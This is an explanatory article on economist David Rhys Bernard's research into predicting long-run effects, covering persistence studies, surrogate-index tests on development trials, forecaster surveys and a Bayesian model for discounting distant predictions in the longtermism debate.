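# David Rhys Bernard on long-range forecasting and the case for putting AI risk first

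## Who is David Rhys Bernard, and why does he study whether long-run effects can be predicted?

David Rhys Bernard is an economist who studies how well people can predict the effects an action will have years later. He began with social programmes in poor countries, where researchers can eventually compare predicted effects with measured ones. He has since applied the question to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a main priority now.

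Bernard studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick, then took a master's and a doctorate at the Paris School of Economics. During the doctorate he won an award to work at UC Berkeley, and his Fulbright profile says his research focuses on methods for estimating long-term impacts. He defended his thesis, *Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods*, on 12 September 2023, according to the Paris School of Economics. Alongside the PhD he worked for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He joined the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in January 2024, according to its staff page. He researched priorities among global catastrophic risks (GCRs) there and led that team for the year before it closed. He now works in grantmaking. His title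 is GCR Capacity Building Program Officer in the profile beside his essay *You should turn your project into an organization*, but "Associate Program Officer" on the staff page, which appears to be an earlier title.

### The objection he set out to test

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney presents longtermism as one answer to the question of which problems a person should try to solve. The usual argument for it compares options by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one grant will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people will live provided humanity survives, the second grant has an expected value of a million lives. These figures are invented, but estimates of how many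 people could one day exist are so large that the calculation tends to favor reducing the risk of extinction. Existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, then looks like the best thing to work on.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which actions make the far future better. Call an action's short-run effects S and its long-run effects L. The choice between actions A and B then turns on

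(S_A − S_B) + (L_A − L_B).

The long-run effects, L, may be vastly larger than the short-run effects, S. But if nobody has any evidence about whether A or B has the better long-run effects, the expected value of L_A − L_B is zero, and the choice depends on the short-run effects. G. E. Moore raised this worry in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he held that people can claim to calculate the effects of their actions only within an "immediate" future. Longtermists can answer that extinction is a special case because it is permanent, and we can know that without tracing a chain of events through the centuries. But they still need a forecast that a particular grant will lower the risk of extinction.

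Bernard has called the ability to predict long-run effects "an important crux" for him, meaning a question whose answer would shift his view of a larger one. He thought it generally mattered more to people who lean towards near-term causes than to those who lean longtermist. He and the economist Eva Vivalt have also written a book chapter, "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?" The competition essay *Bridging Data and Humanity* responds to it.

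In 2023 he wrote for the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series of Rethink Priorities reports on whether expected value favours existential risk reduction over all other causes. His contributions cover how much weight long-range predictions deserve and the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

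### Forecasting the world and forecasting a difference

A state forecast is a prediction of what the world will be like, such as what average income in Kenya will be in 2040. An impact forecast is a prediction of what difference an action will make, such as how much more a group of Kenyan children will earn in 2040 because a charity treated them for worms. People who are good at one kind of forecasting aren't necessarily good at the other.

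State forecasts have some track record. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six models on ten economic variables. For variables that tend to return to a stable average, two of the models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Older human forecasts are less informative. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasting exercises and found that many forecasters had been too vague to score.

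Impact forecasts are harder to score even when they are precise. In 2040 we can see how the treated children turned out, but not how they would have turned out without the pills, so researchers need a substitute for that missing comparison. Economic historians look for one in the past, and their persistence studies are the main evidence on effects that last for centuries. Development economists create one by running randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people to a treatment or a control group by chance.

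### How a persistence study works

A persistence study tests whether a past event still affects outcomes generations or centuries later. In *Persistence studies* (2022), Cioni, Federico and Vasta found 75 such articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001. In one of the best known, from 2011, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon argued that the slave trade made Africans less trusting, and that this distrust persists today. Slave catching mostly set Africans against other Africans, so parents had good reason to teach their children to be wary.

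Jaime Sevilla, in *Persistence*, a critical review of seven of these papers on which Bernard gave feedback, describes how researchers build such a case. They start with a correlation, and fit a regression of the form

outcome = α + β × exposure + γ × controls + error.

Here the exposure is the intensity of the slave trade where a person's ancestors lived, the outcome is how much trust that person reports in a modern survey, and the controls are other factors that might explain differences in trust. Exposure and outcome are both expressed in standard deviations (a measure of spread), so β is the change in trust associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in slave trading. In Sevilla's replication, β is −0.19.

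But slavers may have done best in places where people already distrusted one another. To get from correlation to cause, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which some factor, called an instrument, changed the exposure and could have affected the outcome only through that change. Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast. They predicted slave exports from distance alone and then related trust to the predicted exports, which brings the estimate down to −0.10. The result depends on the assumption that living near the coast didn't affect trust in other ways, such as through trade, and whether to accept that is mostly a matter of judgement.

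The last step is to identify the mechanism. Nunn and Wantchekon compared people by their ancestors' exposure while holding constant the exposure of the area where those people live now. Any remaining difference must have been passed down through families, although this method cannot separate upbringing from genes.

Sevilla went through a leading result from each of the seven papers. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which he increased to account for the number of outcomes each paper had tested. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

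| Past exposure and later outcome | Correlation | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slave exports; African incomes in 2000 | −0.49 (0.17) | −0.36 (0.34) |
| Slave exports; trust in 2005 | −0.19 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| Ancestral plough use; women in paid work in 2000 | −0.32 (0.27) | −0.78 (0.66) |
| Centuries under the Western Church; individualism and related traits in 2014 | 0.49 (0.11) | none |
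| Pogroms of 1348–50; German anti-Semitism, 1920–45 | 0.11 (0.08) | none |
| Medieval South Asian ports; Hindu–Muslim conflict, 1850–1950 | −0.17 (0.07) | −0.16 (0.56) |
| Self-governing medieval Italian cities; medals for resisting fascism, 1943–45 | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.11 (0.04) |

When he pooled the sizes and ignored the signs, he got 0.28 (standard error 0.13) for the correlations and 0.11 (0.02) for the causal estimates. The pooling is naive, as he says, because he had picked the results that best survived his own checks, from papers whose authors had presumably picked their topics because there was something to find. So 0.28 can't be used to estimate the effect of an arbitrary past event. The causal figure is less reliable than its small standard error suggests, because it rests almost entirely on two of the five estimates, those from the trust study and the Italian medals. The other three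 are so uncertain that they carry almost no weight. The medals estimate comes from Sevilla's own new analysis, and he describes himself as "cautiously optimistic but not convinced" by it. He also couldn't establish whether effects fade, hold steady or grow over the centuries, and the cost-effectiveness of trying to change a culture for the long run might depend on this.

### How the method can mislead

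Places near each other tend to be alike, in religion as well as rainfall. Because of this spatial autocorrelation, 250 towns may provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly (2024) showed the effect with a simulation in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" number. Both numbers varied gradually across the map, but they were unrelated to each other. Then they repeatedly regressed one on the other. A t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) beyond about 2 normally counts as significant, and chance should produce one only about 5% of the time. In the simulation, 38% of runs produced one, and 8% produced a t-statistic beyond 4.

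Selective reporting is a separate problem. Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, notes that N historical variables and M modern outcomes allow N × M regressions, of which one in twenty will pass the usual test by luck. With a hundred of each, that makes 500 false discoveries. He knows of no paper showing that places with many witch trials hold harsher attitudes to women today, though there are good reasons to expect it, and he suspects that the link cannot be proven. Sevilla calculated how many hypotheses an author would have had to try for a result to lose its significance. The answer was two for the plough study and 648 million for the study of the Western Church.

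Researchers can find a solid correlation and still explain it wrongly. Kaliningrad was the German city of Königsberg until 1945, when its people fled or the Soviets expelled them. Economists found that self-employment within each industry was broadly similar in 1925 and 2010, and suggested that the newcomers had somehow become aware of local enterprise and passed that awareness on. Voth instead attributes the similarity to the factories and infrastructure, which remained in place and which the Soviets repaired. Once the regression includes the industrial structure of 1925, self-employment rates from that year no longer predict those in 2010.

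### The dispute over the statistics

Morgan Kelly, of University College Dublin, began the argument in 2019 with a paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. It used artificial data to show that even modest spatial correlation can make significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly ran three basic checks for spatial trends on 25 studies from leading journals. Effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost their significance.

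Voth, whose own study of medieval pogroms was among those Kelly had criticised, replied that Kelly had tested the wrong regressions. Kelly used the first and simplest regression in each paper, without the geographic controls that came later. In a study linking Protestantism to schooling in nineteenth-century Prussia, random spatial noise outperformed the real variable 56% of the time in the simple regression, but 1% of the time with the full controls. Voth concluded that persistence is real, though he conceded that fishing for results and publication bias are real problems and that many papers leave the mechanism unexplained.

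The complaint about simple regressions was fair, and the later paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (*Journal of International Economics*, 2025), addresses it. Conley and Kelly took a leading regression with the full set of controls from each of 30 studies. They added variables that absorb broad geographical trends and calculated standard errors from a few large clusters of places, usually four. Most of the original papers had reported p-values around 0.001 or lower. Under the new procedure, 2 of the 30 effects were significant at the 5% level, and 2 more at the 10% level.

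The effects could still be real, because data this clumped might well hide an effect of moderate size. Conley and Kelly themselves write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Voth now works on the statistical problem too. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) supplies software for detecting and correcting one form of it.

Other recent work has re-examined the underlying data and code. Joseph Francis used language models to recode the historical sources behind the pogrom study and judged its results fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated*, reply that he changed roughly 8% of the codings and made many historical and linguistic mistakes, and that their conclusions hold even with his changes. They are defending their own paper, but they also compare nearby towns with and without a pogrom, which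 partly addresses the worry about geography. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, re-examined a study that links a changeable ancestral climate to a weaker attachment to tradition. They found several major mismatches between the article and its code, and the relationship was less clear-cut once they fixed them.

Jerven and Suesse (2025), in *On the persistence of persistence*, examined the years between cause and outcome, which most persistence studies skip. They used tax revenues from 1900 to 2015 to measure how capable African states were. The supposed effects of population density and of the colonising country's identity did not persist through the period, while those of slave exports and settler mortality were more persistent. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that some events have had effects lasting centuries, but we know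 almost nothing about how large such effects usually are.

### Lasting effects and foreseeable ones

Even if all the famous results are correct, the longtermist's case also requires that someone alive at the time could have foreseen the effect and acted on it. No slave trader in 1700 could have forecast the answers to a trust survey in 2005. Economists found that link by searching many past events for ones that had lasting effects, whereas a forecaster has to choose the event in advance. The distinction between state and impact forecasts also matters here. Voth reports that income per head in 1500 explains 20% of the variation in incomes in 1998. That would have helped somebody guess which countries would be rich, but it would not have helped a ruler in 1500 decide what to do.

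Long-run effects are also hard to measure because the result can depend on when researchers look. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence*, a blog post on research in historical political economy, describes parts of Greece where the German army massacred civilians in the Second World War. German car sales there fell unusually far during the Greek debt crisis, when relations between the two countries soured. The same comparison in earlier years showed no sign of anti-German feeling, so a researcher who had stopped then would have concluded that the massacres no longer mattered. An effect can also change sign. Among Europe's former colonies, the most densely populated places in 1500 had the lowest incomes by the late twentieth century, but a comparison that stopped in 1650 might well have shown those places still prospering.

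Persistence studies count against the extreme view that all effects disappear within a few decades, which would leave no long-run effects to predict. In an October 2023 reply on the EA Forum, Bernard called longer-run tests in economic history "a very natural extension" of his own. He had considered possible datasets during his PhD but lacked the capacity to take on the project.

### Why he turned to long-running trials

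A trial removes most of these difficulties. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so the control group shows what would have happened without it. They also choose the intervention before they know whether it will have a lasting effect. Bernard can then get a prediction of the later effect from the early results and compare it with what the trial later measured. He has done this with predictions from people who answered a forecasting survey and from the surrogate index, a statistical method that predicts a long-run outcome from several short-run ones.

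RCTs cover much shorter spans than the centuries, or far longer, that longtermists have in mind. In a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Bernard said that long trials are hard because researchers must follow thousands of people for years, and that development economists had been running RCTs for only about two decades. His example was a deworming trial that measured adult income and food consumption 15 years after the treatment. Bernard's reason for starting with shorter spans was that nobody yet knew whether prediction worked over five, ten or twenty years, and it made sense to find out about ten before attempting a hundred. Success at ten years would leave the hundred-year question open, though failure would be a bad sign. After his first results, he told the audience to be "pretty skeptical" of strong claims to predict the impact of present actions 50 or 100 years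 out. He added that this was only an economist's perspective, and that other disciplines very likely had better methods.

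## How accurately can statistical models and people predict effects years ahead?

Bernard tries to predict a trial's later treatment effect from its early results. A treatment effect is the difference the intervention makes to an outcome. He divides each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome in the control group, which puts effects on income, schooling and health on one scale.

### The surrogate index

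Doctors testing a cancer drug can't always wait to see how long patients live, so they may check whether tumours shrink, using tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Social programmes usually work through several channels, and a single early measurement is unlikely to capture them all. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many short-run outcomes into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

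Suppose a charity pays families to keep their children in school. After two years researchers know the children's attendance and test scores, but they want the effect on income at 30. With invented numbers, all in standard deviations, they would proceed like this:

1. They find a separate set of people whose attendance, test scores and adult income are all on record, and fit a regression. Say it gives income = 0.4 × attendance + 0.3 × test score.
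2. They apply this formula to every child in the trial. A child's predicted income is that child's surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index in the treatment and control groups. If the payments raised attendance by 0.20 and test scores by 0.10, the predicted effect on income is (0.4 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.10) = 0.11.

The prediction is right only if the payments affect income entirely through attendance and test scores. Economists call this the surrogacy assumption. Suppose the payments also make children more confident, which adds another 0.05 to their income, but nobody measured confidence. The true effect is then 0.16, and the prediction misses nearly a third of it.

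Predictions can also be too high. If ambitious parents both send their children to school more often and help them find good jobs, the regression will overstate how much attendance raises income. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) notes that people in the older data may also have received further investments later, in which case the regression wrongly attributes the resulting gains to their early outcomes.

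In an encouraging early test, Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job training experiment at several sites in California. Employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. But the test covered only one programme, and the early and late measurements were both of employment.

### The test on nine trials

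In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang ran the same kind of check on nine trials in development economics, with outcomes between 5 and 20 years after treatment. The interventions included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming in Kenya, and psychotherapy for depressed pregnant women in Pakistan. Some of the effects would have been hard to foresee. In Uganda, the grants had clear effects after two and four years, but most had faded by year nine because the control group caught up. In India, the effects of a programme that gave very poor households assets and training grew for seven years.

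For each late outcome, they estimated the treatment effect twice, once from the outcome itself and once from a surrogate index built on earlier survey rounds. They fitted the prediction formula to the trial's own control group. This makes the test easier than real use, where researchers have to fit the formula to a separate dataset and hope that it also holds in the trial.

The researchers tried five ways of fitting the formula, including one of their own called the M-lasso. A lasso is a regression that drops weak predictors. The standard lasso keeps only the short-run outcomes that help predict the long-run one. The M-lasso (M for mediation) also keeps those that help predict who received the treatment, because the treatment may work partly through the outcomes it changes. An ordinary regression on the selected outcomes then gives the formula.

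All five methods gave estimates that were too low on average. The M-lasso's estimates fell short by 0.050 standard deviations (standard error 0.025). The true effects averaged only 0.105 standard deviations, so its predictions were about half the size they should have been.

This average error is the bias of the forecasts. The scatter of the errors around the average is their noise. The two combine as

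mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is a standard deviation. For the M-lasso the bias was 0.050 and the noise 0.089, which makes the typical error √(0.050² + 0.089²) = 0.102. This is almost as large as the average effect that the method was meant to predict. The choice of method made little difference, with typical errors between 0.102 and 0.115.

### Why the predictions were too low

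The most likely reason is that the surveys didn't measure some of the channels. If deworming raises income partly through education and partly through social skills, and nobody measured the skills, the prediction will include only the income gain that comes through education.

Bernard and colleagues suggest a further cause, which is that their formula predicted outcomes too close to the average for people whose real outcomes were unusually high or low. Those predictions were only about 12% as far from the average as the real outcomes were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any regression's predictions vary less than the outcomes do. If the surrogacy assumption held, these errors would cancel out within each group, and the estimated difference between the groups would still be right.

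Surprisingly, adding background information such as household wealth made the bias slightly worse. Wealthier children are more likely both to finish high school and to go to university, so a formula that leaves out wealth overstates the value of high school. This seems to have offset some of the underestimate. The researchers don't recommend leaving such information out on purpose, since nobody can count on two errors cancelling.

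Bernard also co-authored a study that used trials from two research networks, J-PAL and Innovations for Poverty Action, to check observational methods, which estimate a programme's effect without random assignment. The study involved no forecasting. He reported on the EA Forum that the best of these methods had a mean bias of −0.025 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. So the lack of randomisation did not by itself cause a large average error, although individual estimates could still be far off. He added that the result doesn't cover bias from researchers choosing which observational studies to publish.

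### Which effects are harder to predict

To test whether errors grow with the forecast horizon, the time between the latest information in a forecast and the outcome, Bernard and colleagues predicted each trial's final results several times, using more of the survey rounds each time. Each extra year of horizon added an estimated 0.006 to the size of the bias, with a standard error of 0.005. Over ten years, that is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to an increase of about 0.16, so it remains unclear whether bias grows with horizon. (Bernard estimates how noise grows with horizon separately, in his work on the distant future.) The trials may also be unusually easy to predict, because researchers tend to return years later when the early effects were large and looked likely to last. State forecasts do seem to become unreliable eventually. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some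 Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, none of the six models was well calibrated 50 years ahead.

The effects of simple interventions may be easier to predict. Bernard and colleagues counted a treatment as simple if it had one component that was the same for everybody, such as a cash transfer or a deworming pill. The average absolute bias was 0.059 for simple treatments and 0.107 for complex ones such as psychotherapy. With only 16 treatments, the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared in the two trials that included both kinds.

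Formulas that were better at predicting people's outcomes were no better at predicting treatment effects. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, and it had no detectable relationship with the bias. This is again the difference between state and impact forecasts, since family background may help a lot in predicting who will earn more without helping at all to predict the effect of a deworming pill.

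### Is the gain in precision worth the bias?

The surrogate index is faster than waiting for long-run results, and it is also more precise. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those of the trials. A person's income at 30 depends partly on luck, illness and other things unrelated to the programme, which makes a trial's own estimate less precise. Predicted income leaves out most of that variation. Bernard and colleagues suggest that even researchers who already have the long-run data might prefer the surrogate estimate, if they are willing to accept some bias in exchange for precision.

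Whether they should depends on how much the bias varies. The table gives the typical error of each estimate, applying the paper's averages to hypothetical trials that assign individuals to two equal groups.

| People in the trial | Trial's own estimate | Surrogate, if bias is always −0.05 | Surrogate, if bias varies as in the nine trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
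| 180 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The surrogate estimate would be the better one in a trial of 400 people if its bias were constant, but with a varying bias it is better only below about 280. The smallest of the nine trials had 408 participants, although trials that assign whole schools or villages are less precise than trials of the same size that assign individuals. Researchers who think their study resembles these nine could add 0.05 to the prediction. That would remove the average bias but not its variation, and would raise the threshold only to about 370 people.

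The errors may vary even more. In a companion post based on eight of the nine trials, Bernard reports a mean error of −0.047 and a standard deviation of 0.133, which covers differences between outcomes within a trial as well as differences between trials. If that standard deviation is right, the surrogate estimate does worse than the alternative in every row of the table.

The 52% figure probably overstates the gain as well. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Participants warned that surrogate estimates can look very precise just because the early measurements explain little of the long-run outcome. The standard error doesn't include the risk that the surrogacy assumption is false. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues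 (2026) partly address this by calculating the range of long-run effects that remain possible when the assumption fails.

The method can still help someone who has to decide now without long-run data. Bernard and colleagues propose treating its estimates as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. The estimates are too low on average, but if the biases follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread the researchers found, nearly three in ten predictions will be too high.

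### Geoffrey's questions

When Bernard and colleagues posted the paper on the EA Forum, a reader asked whether the negative bias was inherent to the method or just a finding from their data. Bernard answered that it was "purely an empirical result", though he expected it to arise in many applications. The method is unbiased when its assumptions hold, which they didn't quite do in these trials.

Geoffrey also asked whether the predictions were too low or too close to zero. Bernard wasn't sure, but he thought the results would fit predictions that were too close to zero, since the programmes mostly do good. The difference matters for a harmful programme, because predictions too close to zero would understate the harm and so wouldn't be a "lower bound" on the effect.

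The trials give some support to shrinkage. On average, a true effect of 0.3 went with a prediction of about 0.09. But sampling error in the trials' estimates would also produce part of this pattern. The paper plots the error of each prediction against the trial's estimate to rule this out, but the trial's sampling error affects both, so the plot can't separate the two explanations.

Geoffrey also raised the case of effects that grow. Investment in a city might do nothing measurable until enough people and firms have gathered there, and it isn't clear how well a surrogate index would predict the later effect. Longtermists would care about such cases more than most people, because they hope to find effects that start small and grow.

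### What online platforms have learned

Technology companies face a similar problem on a shorter timescale. They run experiments for days or weeks but want to know what a product change will do over months or years. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that long-run effects usually have the same sign as short-run ones. Across 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

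They also agreed that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome of interest, is often hard to beat. But they were mostly judging whether it led to the right decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right.

In one exception, Facebook switched off some of the quality checks in its ranking, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active, so a forecast based on the first month would have got the sign of the effect wrong. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are worth running to check the surrogates.

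### Asking people instead

Bernard's proposal on the funding site Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, described a second test, this time of human judgement. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Bernard wanted to know how accuracy declines as forecasts extend further ahead, and when experienced forecasters do better than subject experts.

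To avoid waiting years to score long-range forecasts, Bernard chose seven trials that were already under way and whose results for years 5 to 10 would reach him in spring 2023. Forecasters saw only the early results, typically from about year 2, so someone predicting the effect in year 10 was making an eight-year forecast that Bernard could score within months. The forecasters had one advantage over people making a true eight-year forecast, because they knew what had happened in the wider world in the meantime.

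The 511 participants made 25,980 forecasts. Bernard recruited academics through the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect predictions of their results before publishing them, and lay people through Prolific, a source of paid survey participants. Experienced forecasters were harder to recruit. Bernard had estimated a 75% chance of finding 30 if he received $3,000 in funding. He received it but found fewer than 30 and spent only $1,100. In his report to Manifund, he said he had been "significantly overconfident" and would offer at least $100 an hour next time instead of $50.

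Each forecaster assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, and Bernard scored the answers in two ways. Absolute error is the distance between the centre of the range and the true effect. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the true effect, so confident forecasts that are wrong score badly. Suppose two people predict an effect of 0.10, one with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other with 0.15, and the true effect is 0.25. Both have an absolute error of 0.15, but the confident forecaster's log score is about −2.4 and the cautious one's is about 0.5.

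Experienced forecasters beat academics on the log score, Bernard's preferred measure, but not significantly on absolute error. Both groups beat lay people on both measures. So the experienced forecasters were better than academics at judging how far off they might be, but not significantly better at naming the most likely effect. They were still overconfident, though less so than the other two groups.

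Neither experienced forecasters nor academics consistently beat simple benchmarks, though combining many people's forecasts helped somewhat. Bernard also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, or more detail about the intervention or the place, and found no evidence that any of this improved their accuracy. This suggests that a lack of the right training or information isn't the only reason people predict long-run effects badly.

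DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) report somewhat more encouraging results in *Forecasting Social Science*. They analysed 53,298 forecasts from all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024, and had results for 66 of the projects. The average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, but people generally overestimated effects. The surrogate index errs in the opposite direction, so a funder can't apply the same correction to both.

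Academics did slightly better than other people in this study too, but expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The agreement with Bernard's survey isn't fully independent evidence, since he collected forecasts on the same platform during those years and his projects are probably among the hundred. Unlike Bernard, DellaVigna and Vivalt didn't select projects for their long horizons, which may be one reason their forecasters look better.

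## How much should a prediction about the distant future count?

A prediction with a large error can still be useful if people give it less weight than an accurate one. In *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (2023), part of Rethink Priorities' CURVE sequence, Bernard used the errors from his trials to estimate how much weight a prediction should lose as it reaches further into the future. He concluded that a predicted benefit 561 years away should count for about a tenth of its face value, though that distance ranged from 68 to 13,276 years under other assumptions he tried.

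### Prior, signal and posterior

Suppose someone estimates in two minutes that a charity does ten times as much good as handing out cash. Most people would combine that figure with what they already thought, and they would change their minds much more if the same figure came from a well-run trial. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for treating cost-effectiveness estimates this way in a blog post that Bernard cites. The earlier belief is the prior, the new estimate is the signal, and the combined belief is the posterior.

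Bernard took his model from Duncan Webb, who applied this idea to each future year separately. For a year that is t years away,

signal = true benefit + noise.

The noise averages zero, but its variance (the square of its standard deviation) grows with t. The prior also has a mean of zero. In other words, before seeing any evidence the forecaster thinks an action is as likely to do harm as good in any given year. If the prior and the noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate after seeing the signal is

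posterior = weight × signal,

where

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Say the prior variance is 0.054 and the signal is a benefit of 0.50. If the noise variance is 0.006, the weight on the signal is 0.054/0.060, or 90%, and the posterior is 0.45. If the noise variance is 0.486, the weight is 10% and the posterior is 0.05.

The formula comes from an economics paper, *Myopia and Discounting*, in which Gabaix and Laibson (2017) used it to explain why people seem to care less about later rewards. They imagined someone who cares equally about all times but whose guesses about the value of future events get noisier with distance. That person will act as if later rewards matter less. If the noise variance grows linearly, the weight on a prediction t years ahead is 1/(1 + at), where a is the yearly growth in noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is a hyperbolic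 discount, so its yearly rate falls over time. With Bernard's estimates, the rate starts at about 1.6%, and 10% of the value is left after 561 years. A constant rate of 1.6% would leave about 0.01%.

### How fast noise grows

Bernard started with the surrogate-index predictions for eight of the trials. They were too low by 0.047 standard deviations on average, so he added that amount to each. With the average error removed, the mean squared error equals the variance of the noise.

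He then had to separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of the question. The effect of deworming on income may be harder to predict than its effect on height, and if the long-range questions in a dataset happen to be easy, accuracy will seem not to fall with distance when it does. Prieto (2022) suspected something like this in a set of forecasts by grant investigators, who may avoid making long-range predictions when the task looks hopeless. Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result. To predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years, he could use data up to year 2, which makes an eight-year forecast, or up to year 6, which makes a four-year forecast. Because both forecasts address the same question, a difference in accuracy can't be due to one question being harder than another.

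On this comparison the noise variance grew by 0.0009 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031. When Bernard didn't separate the questions, the slope was 0.0026, with an interval from −0.0006 to 0.0058. The second figure is larger partly because he made that line start at zero error, so its slope reflects the average size of the errors as well as their growth.

Bernard calls the increase of 0.0009 "very small". At that rate, the mean squared error would take 231 years to reach 0.2, which a common rule of thumb in psychology treats as a small effect. But this compares a squared quantity with an unsquared one. A typical error of 0.2 means a mean squared error of 0.04, which would take only 46 years to reach. A footnote in the Rethink Priorities post acknowledges the difference in units but gives a figure of 516 years, apparently from dividing an unsquared error by the slope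 for squared errors. The slip doesn't affect the rest of the analysis, but it makes the growth in noise look slower than it is.

### The 561-year result

For the prior variance, Bernard used the variance of the true long-run effects in the trials, 0.054. The unrounded slope is about 0.000866, which follows from his figure of 231 years. The weight reaches 10% when the noise variance is nine times the prior variance:

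0.000866 × t = 9 × 0.054, so t ≈ 561 years.

The weight falls to a half after about 62 years and to 1% after 6,168. The post's introduction says it takes 1,600 years to fall to 10% and 18,000 to fall to 1%, but those figures are apparently left over from an earlier draft. The post's summary and results table both give lower figures, and the calculation above supports them.

Bernard also tried the upper ends of his confidence intervals and two cases in which noise grows nonlinearly. In these two cases, the noise variance is 0.000866 × t^β, where β is 3/2 if growth speeds up and 2/3 if it slows down.

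| Assumption about noise | Years until weight is 10% | Years until weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred slope (0.0009) | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper end of its interval (0.0031) | 158 | 1,735 |
| Slope without separating questions (0.0026) | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper end of its interval (0.0058) | 84 | 923 |
| Growth speeds up (β = 3/2) | 68 | 337 |
| Growth slows down (β = 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The last two rows exaggerate how much the shape of the curve matters. Bernard chose the values of β and kept the same coefficient, so the three curves already differ within the period he has data for. At 20 years, the accelerating curve has more than four times as much noise as the straight line. If all three curves had the same noise at 20 years, the weight would reach 10% after about 185 years with accelerating noise and about 2,970 years with slowing noise. That range is still wide, but much narrower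 than 68 to 13,276 years.

The straight line also starts at zero noise, although even short-range forecasts in the trials had errors. The corrected errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018. Adding all of that variance from the start would only move the point where the weight falls to 10% from 561 to about 541 years, but it would cut the weight on a one-year forecast from 98% to about 74%. So the model as Bernard ran it probably gives short-run predictions too much weight.

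### What a lasting benefit adds up to

A longtermist might accept the discount and reply that the future is long enough to make up for it. Bernard's post gives the weight for each year but doesn't add the weights together. The totals below show what a predicted benefit of 1 unit a year is worth after discounting. They are new calculations from his formula and estimates, not his own results.

| Benefit lasts | Noise speeds up | Noise grows in a straight line | Noise slows down |
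|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 34 | 177 | 538 |
| 1 million years | 38 | 604 | 16,500 |
| 1 billion years | 38 | 1,035 | 185,000 |

When noise grows in a straight line, the total is ln(1 + at)/a. This grows without limit but very slowly, and each tenfold increase in duration adds only about 144. A benefit that lasts 50 years is worth about 37, and a benefit of the same size per year that lasts a billion years is worth only 28 times as much, instead of 20 million times. If noise grows any faster than a straight line, even a benefit that lasts forever has a finite value.

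This apparent problem for longtermism depends on the predicted benefit staying the same size each year. If the benefit starts at 1 and grows by 0.01 each year, perhaps because the population is growing, the growth eventually cancels the discount. Each distant year is then worth about 0.62, and a billion years are worth over 600 million. Longtermists usually expect the future to be much larger than the present, so many would reject the assumption of a constant benefit.

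The prior mean matters just as much. The posterior is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean, and in the distant future it is almost entirely the prior mean. A mean of only 0.001 a year would add about a million over a billion years, far more than the 1,035 from the signal. Bernard defends a prior mean of zero for an intervention picked at random, because good and bad effects seem equally likely and most social programmes don't work. He accepts that the prior should be higher for interventions already selected as promising, although whoever selected them should have started close to zero. His argument seems right for the next few decades, but over a billion years the conclusion depends on the mean being almost exactly zero, and nobody has evidence that precise.

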